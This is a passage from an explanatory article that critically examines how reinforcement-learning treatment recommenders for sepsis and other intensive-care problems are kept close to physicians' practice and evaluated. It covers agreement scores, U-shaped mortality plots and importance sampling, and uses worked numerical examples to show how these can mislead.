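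A less obvious weakness is that, during optimisation, the formula replaces the patient's measured vital signs and laboratory values with H's estimates, and H's only inputs are age, sex and fluids. Two 58-year-old women who had received the same fluids would get the same recommendation even if one had a normal lactate and the other's was ten times higher. Gupta and colleagues call their recommendations patient-specific, but as they wrote the formula, a patient's condition can affect the recommendation only through the fluids a physician has already chosen.

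Gupta and colleagues tried to measure how much the physician's starting dose contributes. They ran the optimiser again from random starting amounts between 0 and 0.1 for each fluid. Predicted mortality was lower when it started from the physicians' amounts, and they concluded that having a human in the loop helps. However, the random amounts were all close to zero, so the experiment compared the physicians' amounts with very little of any fluid, not with another treatment plan. The gap also narrowed as the budget grew, and with a large enough budget, predicted mortality was nearly as low when the optimiser started from the random amounts. The "human in the loop" was an average taken from the record, and no physician saw or rejected a recommendation.

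### More sugar and less salt

On average, the system recommended more of all three dextrose solutions and less saline and lactated Ringer's. The largest reported change was in D5LR. With a budget of 0.9, the average increase was 0.47 for patients whom the network classed as likely to die and 0.51 for the others, about half the range of amounts in the data. The two increases are nearly the same, which is odd for a system meant to tailor treatment to the patient.

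The current Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline instead suggests an initial 30 mL/kg of salt solution, a category that includes saline and lactated Ringer's. D5W contains no salt. Once the body has used up the sugar, the remaining water spreads through all the tissues and little of it stays in the bloodstream, so D5W is a poor choice for raising blood pressure. D5LR contains the salts but also 50 g of sugar per litre, so a 70 kg patient who received the full 2.1 litres as D5LR would get 105 g of sugar within three hours.

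The conflict is somewhat indirect, because the guideline covers the first hours and the network learned from averages over whole visits. A patient could receive lactated Ringer's at first and dextrose solutions days later. But the system cannot distinguish these phases, and a physician who followed its recommendation at the start of septic shock would depart from the guideline.

Confounding is a more likely explanation for the advice than a hidden benefit of sugar. Physicians give large volumes of saline and lactated Ringer's to patients whose circulation is failing. They more often give dextrose solutions to patients who need water, some energy or a carrier for another substance, and the study's fluid totals include bags of dextrose solution that carried potassium. A network trained on such records would tend to associate saline with death and dextrose with survival even if both fluids were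 equally good. The model also left out vasopressors and antibiotics, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge as an important limitation. Without the noradrenaline dose, the network lacks one of the clearest signs that a patient is in shock.

### Offering several doses

The budget keeps a recommendation near one physician's dose, but the optimiser still sets the final amounts. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) left the final choice to the clinician. Their system recommends a set of treatments with similar predicted results, and the clinician picks one using information the system lacks, such as side effects or the patient's wishes.

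A treatment a belongs to the set for state s if

Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s).

V* is the best value achievable from that state, and ζ (zeta) is the loss the designers are willing to accept. Q is the value of giving treatment a in the current window and the worst treatment the set allows in every later window. The worst case matters because small losses add up. If a clinician gave up 5% of the remaining value in each of twelve windows, only 54% would be left.

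In the example of the woman with pneumonia, the recommended dose had a value of 71 and the dose her physician chose had a value of 53. If those values already allowed for the worst later choices, a ζ of 0.05 would put the threshold at 67.5. The screen would then show doses valued at 68 or 70 alongside the recommended one, but not her physician's dose.

Tang and colleagues applied the method to 20,940 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, again with 750 states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. They allowed only treatments that physicians had given at least five times in the same state. With ζ at 0.05, the clinician had more than one treatment to choose from in only half the states. Healthier patients had more options on average, which fits the idea that the exact dose matters less when a patient is stable.

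Some of the sets look strange. In certain states, the system rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that their outcomes were similar either way, but confounding could also explain the result. Whatever the explanation, a clinician could not treat those options as interchangeable.

The AI Clinician's scale gives 100 for survival and −100 for death, and patients in the test data averaged 73.1. Using past records, Tang and colleagues estimated that the single best treatment in each state would score 91.6 and the sets 84.3. If we take these scores at face value and ignore the discount on later rewards, deaths in hospital would fall from about 13% to 4% with the single best treatment and to 8% with the sets. Improvements of this size are hard to believe because the large sepsis trials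 found almost no difference in deaths between fluid strategies. Tang and colleagues stress the limits of such estimates and say their main aim was to find reasonable alternatives.

The value of a set also depends on what clinicians do with it, as Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) show in *Set-Valued Policy Learning*. For example, a set might contain two treatments with survival rates of 90% and 80%, where past physicians chose the better one three times as often as the other. Expected survival is 80% if clinicians always pick the worse treatment, 85% if they pick at random and 87.5% if they choose as past physicians did. Nobody can know which figure applies until clinicians are given the set.

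Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues also give the set a different meaning. One of their methods calculates a range of plausible outcomes for each treatment and drops a treatment only if its best plausible outcome is worse than the leading treatment's worst plausible outcome. A large set may mean that the treatments are equally good or that there are too few data to separate them. Tang and colleagues' sets don't distinguish between these cases, because a treatment can fall within 5% of the best based on a very uncertain estimate.

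Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues trained their methods on 32,480 accident records to advise on massive blood transfusion. All the methods gave estimated results close to those of the clinicians, which is a more modest and more believable finding than a 22% fall in mortality. The version they preferred left the decision to the clinician for 15% of the patients in the test data.

### Penalties for unusual treatment

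Designers can also build a preference for ordinary practice into the training. An algorithm that learns from a fixed set of records may overestimate the value of a treatment that physicians almost never used, because the records contain too little data on it to correct the error. Conservative Q-learning, a common remedy, lowers the values of such treatments during training, but *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the algorithm may still overvalue treatments with little support in the records.

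Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, used a penalty for departing from the recorded dose. Their system recommends hourly doses of sedatives and painkillers, and it learned from 47,144 intensive care stays by minimising the average of

−λ Q(s, π(s)) + ‖π(s) − a‖².

The first part rewards doses with a high predicted value. The second part is the squared distance between the recommended dose π(s) and the recorded dose a, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. If the recorded dose is 4 units, the squared distance is 1 for a recommendation of 5 units and 4 for a recommendation of 6, so the policy makes large changes only when the predicted gain is large. Unlike Gupta and colleagues' budget, this penalty sets no firm limit, and it applies only during training, so the finished system doesn't need the physician's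 intended dose as an input.

Romero-Hernández and Camara trained one policy to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge, with a death counting far more than pain. On average, both policies recommended doses close to the recorded ones. But patients died slightly more often when their treatment more closely resembled the pain-only policy (a rank correlation of 0.12), and less often when it more closely resembled the other policy (−0.32).

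The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. For them, the pain-only policy raised opioids and restricted propofol, a sedative, while the other policy did the reverse. Because of confounding, these correlations do not show that either policy would cause or prevent deaths. But staying close to practice on average is a weak guarantee of safety, since two policies can both do so and still recommend opposite changes for some of the most vulnerable patients.

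A penalty can instead apply to treatments that are unusual for the kind of patient, whatever the individual physician did. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, measured how far each recorded combination of patient state and treatment was from its ten nearest neighbours in the data. The 30% with the shortest distances incurred no penalty, and the rest lost more reward the greater the distance. Because the distance also depends on the patient's condition, an ordinary treatment can be penalised if the patient is unusual.

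On sepsis records from MIMIC-III, the policy trained with this penalty matched physicians' treatments 64.2% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the same method without it. Agreement can fall because a policy can avoid rare treatments and still prefer a common treatment other than the one the physician chose. Wanjari also reports that the penalty changed a small disadvantage against clinicians (−0.017) to a small advantage (0.014). But those figures come from the algorithm's own value estimates, as did those in Gupta and colleagues' study six years earlier, so they are not an independent test of the improvement.

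### The price of staying close

A policy that stays close to practice is easier to evaluate because more past patients received something like the treatment it recommends. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, measured this on 11,482 patients with sepsis. They grouped similar patients and built policies that choose only among the one, two or three most common treatments in each group, in proportion to how often physicians had used them. For comparison, they evaluated reinforcement learning policies and one that picks treatments at random. Survival again scored 100 and death −100. The last column below gives the effective sample size, which is roughly how many patients in the test data contribute to the estimate.

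| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' recorded treatment | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Three most common treatments | 75.1 | 629 |
| Two most common treatments | 74.6 | 278 |
| Most common treatment only | 74.1 | 64 |
| Deep Q-learning (a reinforcement learning method) | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

The random policy has the best score. If that score were correct, about 99% of patients would survive on doses chosen at random. Both this estimate and the high one for deep Q-learning rest on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. The estimate for the policy that uses the three most common treatments rests on far more evidence, but its advantage over physicians is 3.5 points, or less than two percentage points of survival. When Matsson and colleagues changed the rule to always pick whichever of the three had the best past outcomes, the estimate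 rose to 85.3 and the effective sample size fell to 7. Even a policy confined to common treatments can be hard to evaluate, because few patients will have received exactly the treatments it chooses in every window.

Patient records may contain almost no information about the effects of rare treatments. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examined ICU-Sepsis, a widely used simulation built from MIMIC-III. The simulation has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, which makes 17,825 combinations, but only 2,238 of them occurred often enough for its designers to estimate what happens next. The designers had to make up the effects of the rest. By default, a rare treatment has the average effect of the common treatments in the same state. Under an alternative setting, the patient dies.

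That choice can decide the result. A policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 78% under the first assumption and 1% under the second, while a policy that uses only well-recorded treatments gets the same score under both. Alif and colleagues point out that a rarely given treatment is not necessarily unsafe. Its effect is unknown, and a penalty for using it reflects that lack of knowledge rather than evidence of harm. The simulation's estimates for well-recorded treatments can also be wrong, because they come from a limited number of patients. In tests on simulated patients whose true outcomes were known, such errors reversed some rankings between policies that never used a rare treatment.

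Physicians sometimes depart from common practice. In ICU-Sepsis, the clinician policy chooses at least one rare treatment in 48% of simulated stays. An algorithm limited to common treatments is therefore more conventional than the physicians it learned from. The limit might remove some careless decisions, but it would also remove unusual doses that physicians chose for good reasons.

Restricting how far a policy can depart from physicians' decisions limits how much it can improve survival. If a policy changes treatment for 10% of patients and raises their chance of survival by 20 percentage points, overall survival rises by only two points. The restriction does the most harm where common practice is furthest from the best treatment. If a system could have changed the old ventilator setting of 12 mL per kilogram by at most 1 mL, it would never have reached the safer setting of 6. A penalty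 for unusual treatment would also have made the algorithm less likely to recommend 6.

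## What does agreement between the two doses measure?

Designers who keep an algorithm close to physicians' practice usually report how often its doses agree with the physicians'. They have several scores for this, which can rank two algorithms in opposite orders, and a rule that no physician would follow scores high on some of them.

### Scoring one pair of doses

The woman with pneumonia received 700 mL of fluid and noradrenaline at 0.06, while the recommendation was 110 mL and 0.14. Five common scores treat this pair differently:

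- An exact match requires both doses of each drug to fall in the same level. Here neither drug matches.
- A match within one level allows a difference of one step on the scale from 0 to 4. The noradrenaline doses pass, at levels 1 and 2. The fluid doses fail, at levels 4 and 2.
- The mean absolute difference is the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction. For this window the gaps are 590 mL and 0.08.
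- Chance-corrected agreement, such as the κ calculated for the Glasgow consultants, needs many windows, so it has no value for a single pair.
- The probability of the recorded action applies to policies that spread their recommendation over several treatments. If the policy gives her recorded combination a probability of 30%, the score for this window is 0.30.

The last score distinguishes policies that exact matching counts the same. Two policies might both rank another dose first for her, but one might assign the recorded dose a probability of 45% and the other 1%. Wanjari reports both scores for the two sepsis policies. They matched physicians in 68.7% and 64.2% of decisions, but their average probabilities for the recorded action were almost equal, at 0.574 and 0.568. Much of the difference in matches may therefore come from close calls, where a small shift in probability changes which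 treatment ranks first.

### The rule that never gives a vasopressor

Most patients with sepsis are not on a vasopressor most of the time. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* (Drudi, Mollura and colleagues, 2024) examined 20,496 admissions in MIMIC-III. Physicians gave no vasopressor in about 85% of the four-hour windows and used the highest dose level in about 4%.

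In 1,000 windows with roughly those proportions, 850 would have no vasopressor, and 40, 35, 35 and 40 would have the four dose levels, from lowest to highest. Suppose one rule never recommends the drug. A second rule recommends the recorded level in every window where physicians gave the drug, but also recommends level 2 in 170 of the 850 windows where they gave none.

| Score | Never recommends the drug | Recommends it too often |
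|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 85% | 83% |
| Match within one level | 89% | 83% |
| Mean absolute difference, in levels | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| κ | 0 | 0.59 |
| Exact match in the 150 windows with the drug | 0% | 100% |

The first rule does best on the two simplest scores, even though it would leave every patient in septic shock without a vasopressor. But its κ is 0, because its 85% agreement is exactly what chance would produce for a rule that always gives the same answer.

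Some corrections for uneven data help less. One of them, PABAK, is twice the agreement minus one when there are two options. For the decision whether to give a vasopressor, the first rule's agreement of 0.85 would give a PABAK of 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70, which a common scale labels "substantial".

Dividing by a large number also raises the rule's agreement. In their sedation study, Romero-Hernández and Camara divide each absolute difference between the two doses by the highest dose on record for that drug, then define agreement as one minus the mean of the results. Suppose the vasopressor doses in the 150 treated windows average 0.3 and the highest is 2. The rule that never gives the drug would then have about 98% agreement.

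The same imbalance affects models that predict what physicians will do. Sun and Tang built one for the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. With four-hour windows, its AUC was 0.95 when they pooled all the treatments and 0.81 when they calculated an AUC for each treatment and averaged them. A model can get a high pooled AUC largely by giving common treatments higher probabilities. *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (2024) similarly suggests that its sepsis policy overlapped heavily with clinicians' doses because more than 91% of the patients in the data survived, so the policy learned to imitate. The policy also chose zero doses of both drugs more often than the clinicians did.

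Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving out the moments when nobody acted, but the result then depends on what they count as an action. *Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,008 operations at six Chinese hospitals. The scoring problem is the same in surgery as in intensive care. The system recommended changes to propofol and doses of four drugs for heart rate and blood pressure. A recommendation counted as agreement if it and the anaesthesiologist's action involved the same drug within a five-minute window.

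Overall agreement was 73.3%, but without propofol it was 26.3%. In 1,717 of the 5,463 propofol changes that counted as agreement, the recommended dose and the physician's dose moved in opposite directions. If those count as disagreements, overall agreement falls to about 53%.

An agreement percentage also doesn't show whether the system or the physicians treat more often. Chen and colleagues report 29.8% agreement for urapidil, which lowers blood pressure. The anaesthesiologists gave it 460 times and the system recommended it 1,509 times, with 452 of these events overlapping. The system therefore recommended urapidil for 98% of the doses that the anaesthesiologists gave, but only 30% of its recommendations coincided with a dose. Chen and colleagues also warn of a "ground truth fallacy", because the score treats the anaesthesiologists' decisions as correct and nobody reviewed the cases where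 the two differed.

### Dose levels and window lengths

Agreement also depends on where the designers set the boundaries between dose levels. The AI Clinician's highest fluid level covers everything above 530 mL in four hours, so 600 mL and 3,000 mL count as an exact match. The boundary between its two lowest nonzero levels is 50 mL, so 45 mL and 55 mL count as a disagreement.

Sun and Tang used rounder boundaries, which fall at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 mL for a four-hour window. On their scale, the woman's recorded 700 mL is at level 2 and the recommended 110 mL is at level 1. The noradrenaline doses are also one level apart. The recorded and recommended doses therefore match within one level, although the same doses did not on the AI Clinician's scale.

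Window length changes the score in two ways. First, a longer window is more likely to contain some treatment. The woman's noradrenaline started at 13:30, so her four-hour window from 12:00 counts as treated, and the rule that never gives a vasopressor is wrong about it. With one-hour windows, the same rule is right about the first hour and wrong about the other three, so it scores 25%.

Window length also affects agreement over a whole stay. If an algorithm matches the physicians in 90% of windows, and each match is independent of the others, it would match every decision over 72 hours for 15% of patients with four-hour windows, but for only about one patient in 2,000 with one-hour windows. Sun and Tang, who compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 stays, point out that shorter windows give an algorithm more opportunities to diverge from physicians. This matters a great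 deal for importance sampling, which relies on patients whose treatment matched the algorithm's recommendations.

A long window can even make a sensible recommendation look wrong. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient whose blood pressure drops sharply, who receives a vasopressor and who recovers, all within four hours. If the pressure is 50 mmHg for half an hour and 75 for the rest, the average is 72. The record then shows a vasopressor given at a normal pressure. An algorithm that recommends no vasopressor at 72 mmHg disagrees with the record, while one that has learned to give vasopressors at normal pressures agrees with it.

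Shorter windows reduce this problem because, as *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) explains, they bring the recorded state closer to the moment of decision, so the data reflect more of what the physician was reacting to. But they also make the learned policy less stable when the number of patients is limited. The paper calls both one-hour and four-hour windows defensible for sepsis, so two reasonable teams could report different levels of agreement for the same physicians.

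### The curve with its low point at zero

Some researchers have tried to use agreement as evidence of benefit by relating it to patient outcomes. For each patient, they subtract the recorded dose from the recommended dose, then plot the death rate against that gap. The plot is often U-shaped, with the lowest death rate where the gap is zero. This can seem to show that patients did best when their physicians happened to give the dose the algorithm would have recommended.

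Gottesman and colleagues tested this reasoning on 19,275 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III. Their learned policy produced the expected U-shaped curve for both fluids and vasopressors. A policy that picks treatments at random and one that never treats anybody produced similar curves, so the U shape is not evidence for the learned policy. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

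They identified two causes. The first is that sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often. If a policy never treats anyone, the gap is the recorded dose with a minus sign, so the plot shows how death rates rise with the dose patients received.

The second cause is how researchers divide doses into levels. Each of the four nonzero levels holds a quarter of the recorded doses. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the lower levels are all close to zero on a scale that includes the largest doses. For most recommendations, it therefore hardly matters which of these levels the algorithm picks.

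A made-up group of 1,000 patients shows both effects:

| Patients | Recorded fluid | Died | Gap if the policy gives none | Gap if it gives 110 mL | Gap if it gives 320 mL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 mildly ill | 100 mL | 5% | −100 | +10 | +220 |
| 300 moderately ill | 1,000 mL | 15% | −1,000 | −890 | −680 |
| 100 severely ill | 4,000 mL | 45% | −4,000 | −3,890 | −3,680 |

For all three policies, the death rate is lowest nearest zero, and their curves would almost coincide on an axis that runs to 4,000 mL. A random policy that chooses each of the five levels with equal probability picks one of the lower four 80% of the time. Only the top level moves a patient's point very far, so most of the random policy's curve is nearly the same too.

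Suppose that fluid saves lives in this group, and that 60% of the severely ill would die without it. A hospital that adopted the never-treat policy would have at least 15 more deaths. The policy's curve would still be the same as in the table, because every patient in the plot received the recorded dose.

The other arm of the U, where the algorithm recommends much more than the physician gave, can also appear even if following the algorithm would not help patients. A large gap on that side requires a large recommended dose. If the algorithm has learned from physicians to reserve large doses for very sick patients, the patients in that arm will be very sick, and many will die whatever dose they receive.

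Equal-width dose levels would help with the second cause, but Gottesman and colleagues note that nearly all patients would then fall into the lowest few levels, leaving very little data on the sickest patients. They recommend avoiding the plot and asking clinicians whether the policy makes sense.

### The plot after 2018

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) later drew the same plot in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, for a system that recommends exact doses in two-hour windows. They found lower mortality where the gap between the recommended and given doses was small, and wrote that this "demonstrates the validity of our model". Exact doses remove the problem of unequal dose levels, but sicker patients still receive more treatment.

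*Advancing Multi-Organ Disease Care* (2024) drew separate plots for treatments of the brain, circulation and kidneys. Deaths rose steeply as the gap between the recommended vasopressor dose and the clinicians' dose grew, and the paper interpreted this as a sign of how sensitive patients are to that treatment. The same rise would appear if the dose made no difference but large gaps occurred more often in sicker patients.

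*medDreamer* (2025) first split its sepsis patients by SOFA score, a reasonable attempt to compare similar patients, and most groups still showed a V with its low point at zero. However, patients with the same SOFA score can differ a lot in how ill they are, so the split removes only part of the confounding. The group with the highest scores did not show the V, and the paper suggests that this may be because current practice for such patients is known to be suboptimal. On that reading, a V supports the policy and the lack of one counts against the physicians, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against the policy.

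*DeepEN* (2025), on tube feeding in intensive care, interprets its own comparison more carefully. Deaths were lowest where the recommended calories, protein and water were close to what clinicians gave. The paper infers that its policy tends to agree with clinicians about lower-risk patients and to differ from them about higher-risk ones, and says that the data cannot establish causation. That interpretation fits the test by Gottesman and colleagues much better, since it treats the gap between the recommended and given amounts as a marker of the patient's risk.

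Romero-Hernández and Camara replaced the plot with a correlation between agreement and death, which was positive for their pain-only policy and negative for the one that also counted survival. The correlation has the same problem as the plot. They found that the pain-only policy reinforced dosing patterns typical of patients with many other illnesses, while the other policy moved away from those patterns as illnesses accumulated. Because patients with many illnesses die more often anyway, the correlations could have opposite signs simply because the two policies match physicians' doses for different patients.

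### When the algorithm copies a withdrawal of treatment

High agreement can also come from copying decisions that were right for one patient and would be dangerous for another. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026), a paper for the November symposium of the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), calls this "toxic mimicry". In its example, physicians stop the vasopressor when a patient moves to comfort care, because they no longer aim to prolong life. An algorithm given only the numbers may learn to give less of the drug to patients in a desperate condition. Its doses would then match the record closely, and a score such as the mean squared difference would improve.

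Ren and Liao looked for this by altering patients' physiological values instead of comparing doses. They based the changes on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guidelines and observed how the recommended dose responded. In one of the two systems they tested, a Medical Decision Transformer, the vasopressor dose fell as lactate rose, the opposite of what the guidelines would suggest for a deteriorating patient. The other system, whose design included several safeguards against copying the records too closely, responded consistently.

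This kind of test can catch an error that a measure of agreement would count as a success. But it still uses a guideline as its reference standard. It checks whether the dose changes in a sensible direction, not whether the dose would help, so an algorithm could pass and still recommend far too high a dose.

Researchers can also remove such patients before training. Drudi and colleagues excluded patients who had received a vasopressor earlier but none in their last 24 recorded hours, and who died within 24 hours of the end of their data. That rule doesn't exclude patients whose vasopressor was withdrawn shortly before death. It also wouldn't exclude the 84-year-old man whose physicians agreed not to raise his noradrenaline, because he stayed on the drug.

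These patients make one of Wanjari's results harder to interpret. Wanjari reports that agreement in the last few steps of each stay was 86.4% for the policy with a penalty for unusual treatment and 75.0% for the one without. Wanjari argues that high agreement in these steps means the policy has learned how to bring survivors to discharge and how to respond to a crisis in those who die. But survivors close to discharge often need no vasopressor, so a rule that never gives one could also score high agreement. Among patients who died, some of the final decisions may have been to withdraw treatment rather than to respond to a crisis.

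The penalised policy agreed with physicians less often overall, which Wanjari interprets as a sign that it was improving on their decisions rather than copying them. Wanjari also treats the higher agreement at the end of the stay as a sign of safety. Both interpretations could be right, but the agreement scores alone don't show that less agreement is better in the middle of a stay and more is better at the end.

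### Why agreement does not track benefit

A simple model makes the problem clearer. Suppose each decision has two options, one of them better for the patient. Physicians choose the better one with probability q and the algorithm with probability p. If their mistakes are unrelated,

agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q).

The first term covers decisions where both are right, and the second covers decisions where both are wrong. If physicians are right 80% of the time, an algorithm that is right 90% of the time agrees with them in 74% of decisions. An algorithm that copies them perfectly is right only 80% of the time but agrees with them in 100% of decisions, so it has the higher agreement score despite being less accurate.

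If physicians are right half the time, they agree with any algorithm 50% of the time, no matter how often the algorithm is right. If they are right less than half the time, as with the old ventilator setting, better algorithms agree with them less. Low agreement doesn't show that an algorithm is good either, because an algorithm can also disagree with good physicians by being wrong.

Interpreting the score requires knowing q, which nobody knows for fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis. The algorithm also learns from the physicians' records, so in practice its mistakes are related to theirs. Shared mistakes increase agreement without benefiting patients.

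### What disagreements are good for

Comparing the two doses can still help find errors, particularly when people look at individual disagreements instead of averaging them. Some of these errors will be in the data. Komorowski and colleagues found over 10,000 different free-text labels for noradrenaline prescriptions in the American records they used to test the AI Clinician. If a program misread the units for one of those labels, the recorded and recommended doses might differ by a factor of ten for every patient with that label. Those patients would appear at the top of a list of the largest disagreements, even though an average over the whole database could hide the error.

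Other errors come from the algorithm. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured an option that physicians had rarely tried. In another experiment, an algorithm that decided only when to put patients on a ventilator did so noticeably more often than clinicians. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared.

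Single cases can be harder to interpret. Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician with one-hour windows, using 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. They published the chart of one patient whose blood pressure was below the 65 mmHg target for much of 15 hours while their version recommended no treatment. They took this as proof that it had not learned that low blood pressure calls for the drugs.

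Komorowski and colleagues replied that the model was very different from theirs and that one selected patient proves little. They also found it odd that the team treating this patient had tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor. They thought that factors outside the data probably explained this, and that perhaps the patient should not have been in the training data. An agreement score would count in the algorithm's favour any hour in which both it and the team withheld the drug. To find out why the team held back, someone would have to read the patient's notes or ask the people who were there.

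## Can past records show that the machine's treatment would have done better?

Agreement scores do not measure whether patients lived, but off-policy evaluation takes outcomes into account. It uses records of patients treated by physicians to estimate how such patients would have fared under a new policy. The standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to past patients whose treatment more closely matched the new policy. The method is mathematically sound, but very few sepsis patients were treated from start to finish as an algorithm would have recommended, and nobody can be sure that those few were as ill as the rest.

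### Letting a few patients stand in for many

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients in the same state, physicians treated 80 mainly with fluid, and 64 of them survived (80%). They treated the other 20 mainly with noradrenaline, and 18 survived (90%). To estimate survival if everyone had received noradrenaline, we can count each noradrenaline patient five times, so that the 20 represent all 100, and leave out the fluid patients. This gives 5 × 18 / 100, or 90%.

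The estimate for a policy that splits patients evenly between the two treatments would use every patient's record. Each fluid patient would count 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each noradrenaline patient 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times, for an estimate of 85%. In general, a patient's weight is the probability that the new policy gives the treatment the patient received, divided by the probability that physicians gave it.

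The same reasoning extends to a whole stay. Under the clinician policy π₀, the probability of a complete record h, with its states s and treatments a, is

P₀(h) = p(s₁) × π₀(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π₀(a₂ | s₂) × T(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

Here p(s₁) is the chance that a patient starts in state s₁, and T is the chance of each next state, as in the AI Clinician. A new policy π₁ changes only the treatment terms. Its expected result, summed over all possible records, is

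V(π₁) = Σ P₁(h) × R(h) = Σ P₀(h) × [P₁(h) / P₀(h)] × R(h).

The second step only multiplies and divides by the same number, but it turns an average over patients nobody has seen into an average over patients in the database. In the ratio P₁/P₀, the terms p and T cancel, because a given dose has the same effect whoever chose it. What remains is the patient's weight:

w = [π₁(a₁ | s₁) / π₀(a₁ | s₁)] × [π₁(a₂ | s₂) / π₀(a₂ | s₂)] × …

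The estimate is the average of w × R over all patients. It is useful because researchers can calculate it from how physicians chose treatments, without knowing how sepsis progresses.

The woman with pneumonia received a combination that has a 15% probability in her state under the clinician policy. If a new policy raises that probability to 30%, her weight for that window doubles. If the ratio were 2 in each of 13 windows, her final weight would be 8,192. A policy that always recommends 110 mL and 0.14 in her state gives her a weight of zero because she received a different combination. Her whole record then drops out, including the windows where the recommended dose matched the one she received.

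Such uneven weights make the basic estimate unstable. In another sample of 100 patients, 25 might happen to receive noradrenaline instead of the expected 20, and 22 of them might survive. Each still counts five times, so the estimated survival is 110%. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

V = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

This gives 110/125, or 88%. The estimate always falls within the range of the patients' actual outcomes, but it is biased when few patients match. With only one matching patient, it equals that patient's outcome. The bias shrinks as more patients match.

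### What the method takes for granted

Importance sampling gives the right answer only if the records contain every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients in one state look better to their physicians in ways the records don't capture. These 50 have a 95% chance of survival and the other 50 have a 65% chance, whichever treatment they get. Physicians restrict fluid for 30 of the better-looking patients and 10 of the others. About 35 of those 40 patients survive, so importance sampling estimates 87.5% survival if fluid were restricted for everyone, compared with 80% under the physicians' decisions. The policy appears better even though the choice of treatment has no effect on survival. A larger database would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

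According to *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), this condition is likely to fail for sepsis in MIMIC-III, because physicians probably used information that the database lacks. Decisions to stop life support are one example. Ren and Liao cite research in which, among patients who died in intensive care, the share whose life-sustaining treatment had been withdrawn ranged from 0% to 84%. The records they describe do not label the goals of care.

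In each patient state, physicians must also have sometimes given the treatment that the new policy recommends. Otherwise, the records contain no comparable patients from whom to estimate how that treatment would have worked.

Finally, researchers have to estimate π₀ from the same records, and small errors multiply across windows. If physicians gave a treatment 15% of the time and the estimate is 10%, the ratio is 1.5 times too high. The same error in 13 windows would make the weight almost 200 times too high. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) mixes 5% random choice into its estimate of the clinician policy. With 25 possible treatments, every treatment would then have a probability of at least 0.2%, so no single window could multiply a weight by more than 500, although the weight over a whole stay could still be enormous.

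### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Most learned policies recommend one treatment per state, so a patient counts only if the physicians' choice matched the recommendation in every window. The table shows how many of 3,855 patients would match in every window if matches were independent between windows.

| Agreement per window | Full matches over 13 windows | Full matches over 4 windows |
|---|---|---|
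| 90% | 980 | 2,529 |
| 70% | 37 | 926 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 241 |

Gottesman and colleagues held back 3,855 sepsis patients for testing. Stays in their data averaged 13 four-hour windows. On average, only 25 patients had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Even the policy closest to practice, which always chooses the treatment physicians gave most often in each state, left only 167 patients with a weight above zero.

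If 20 of 25 equally weighted patients survived, the true survival rate could plausibly be from 61% to 91%. That range is far too wide for us to detect differences as small as those in the CLASSIC and CLOVERS trials.

The matching patients also had unusually short stays, because a short stay is much easier to match than a long one, as the right-hand column of the table suggests. The 25 patients stayed for 3.7 windows on average, about 15 hours, compared with 52 hours for the whole group. An estimate based on them is of little use for judging the treatment of someone who spends a week in septic shock.

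Counting everyone with a weight above zero is generous, because one patient can carry most of the total. A stricter effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish proposed, is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Ten patients with equal weights give an effective sample size (ESS) of 10. If nine have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 91, the ESS is 1.2.

The effective sample size (ESS) can be very small even in a large database. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of anti-clotting treatment after stroke, one learned policy had an ESS of 93.6 from 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. The paper cites 10% as a common minimum for a reliable estimate. Both policies that Gottesman and colleagues tested also fall below that minimum, at 0.6% and 4.3%.

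### How doing nothing came out on top

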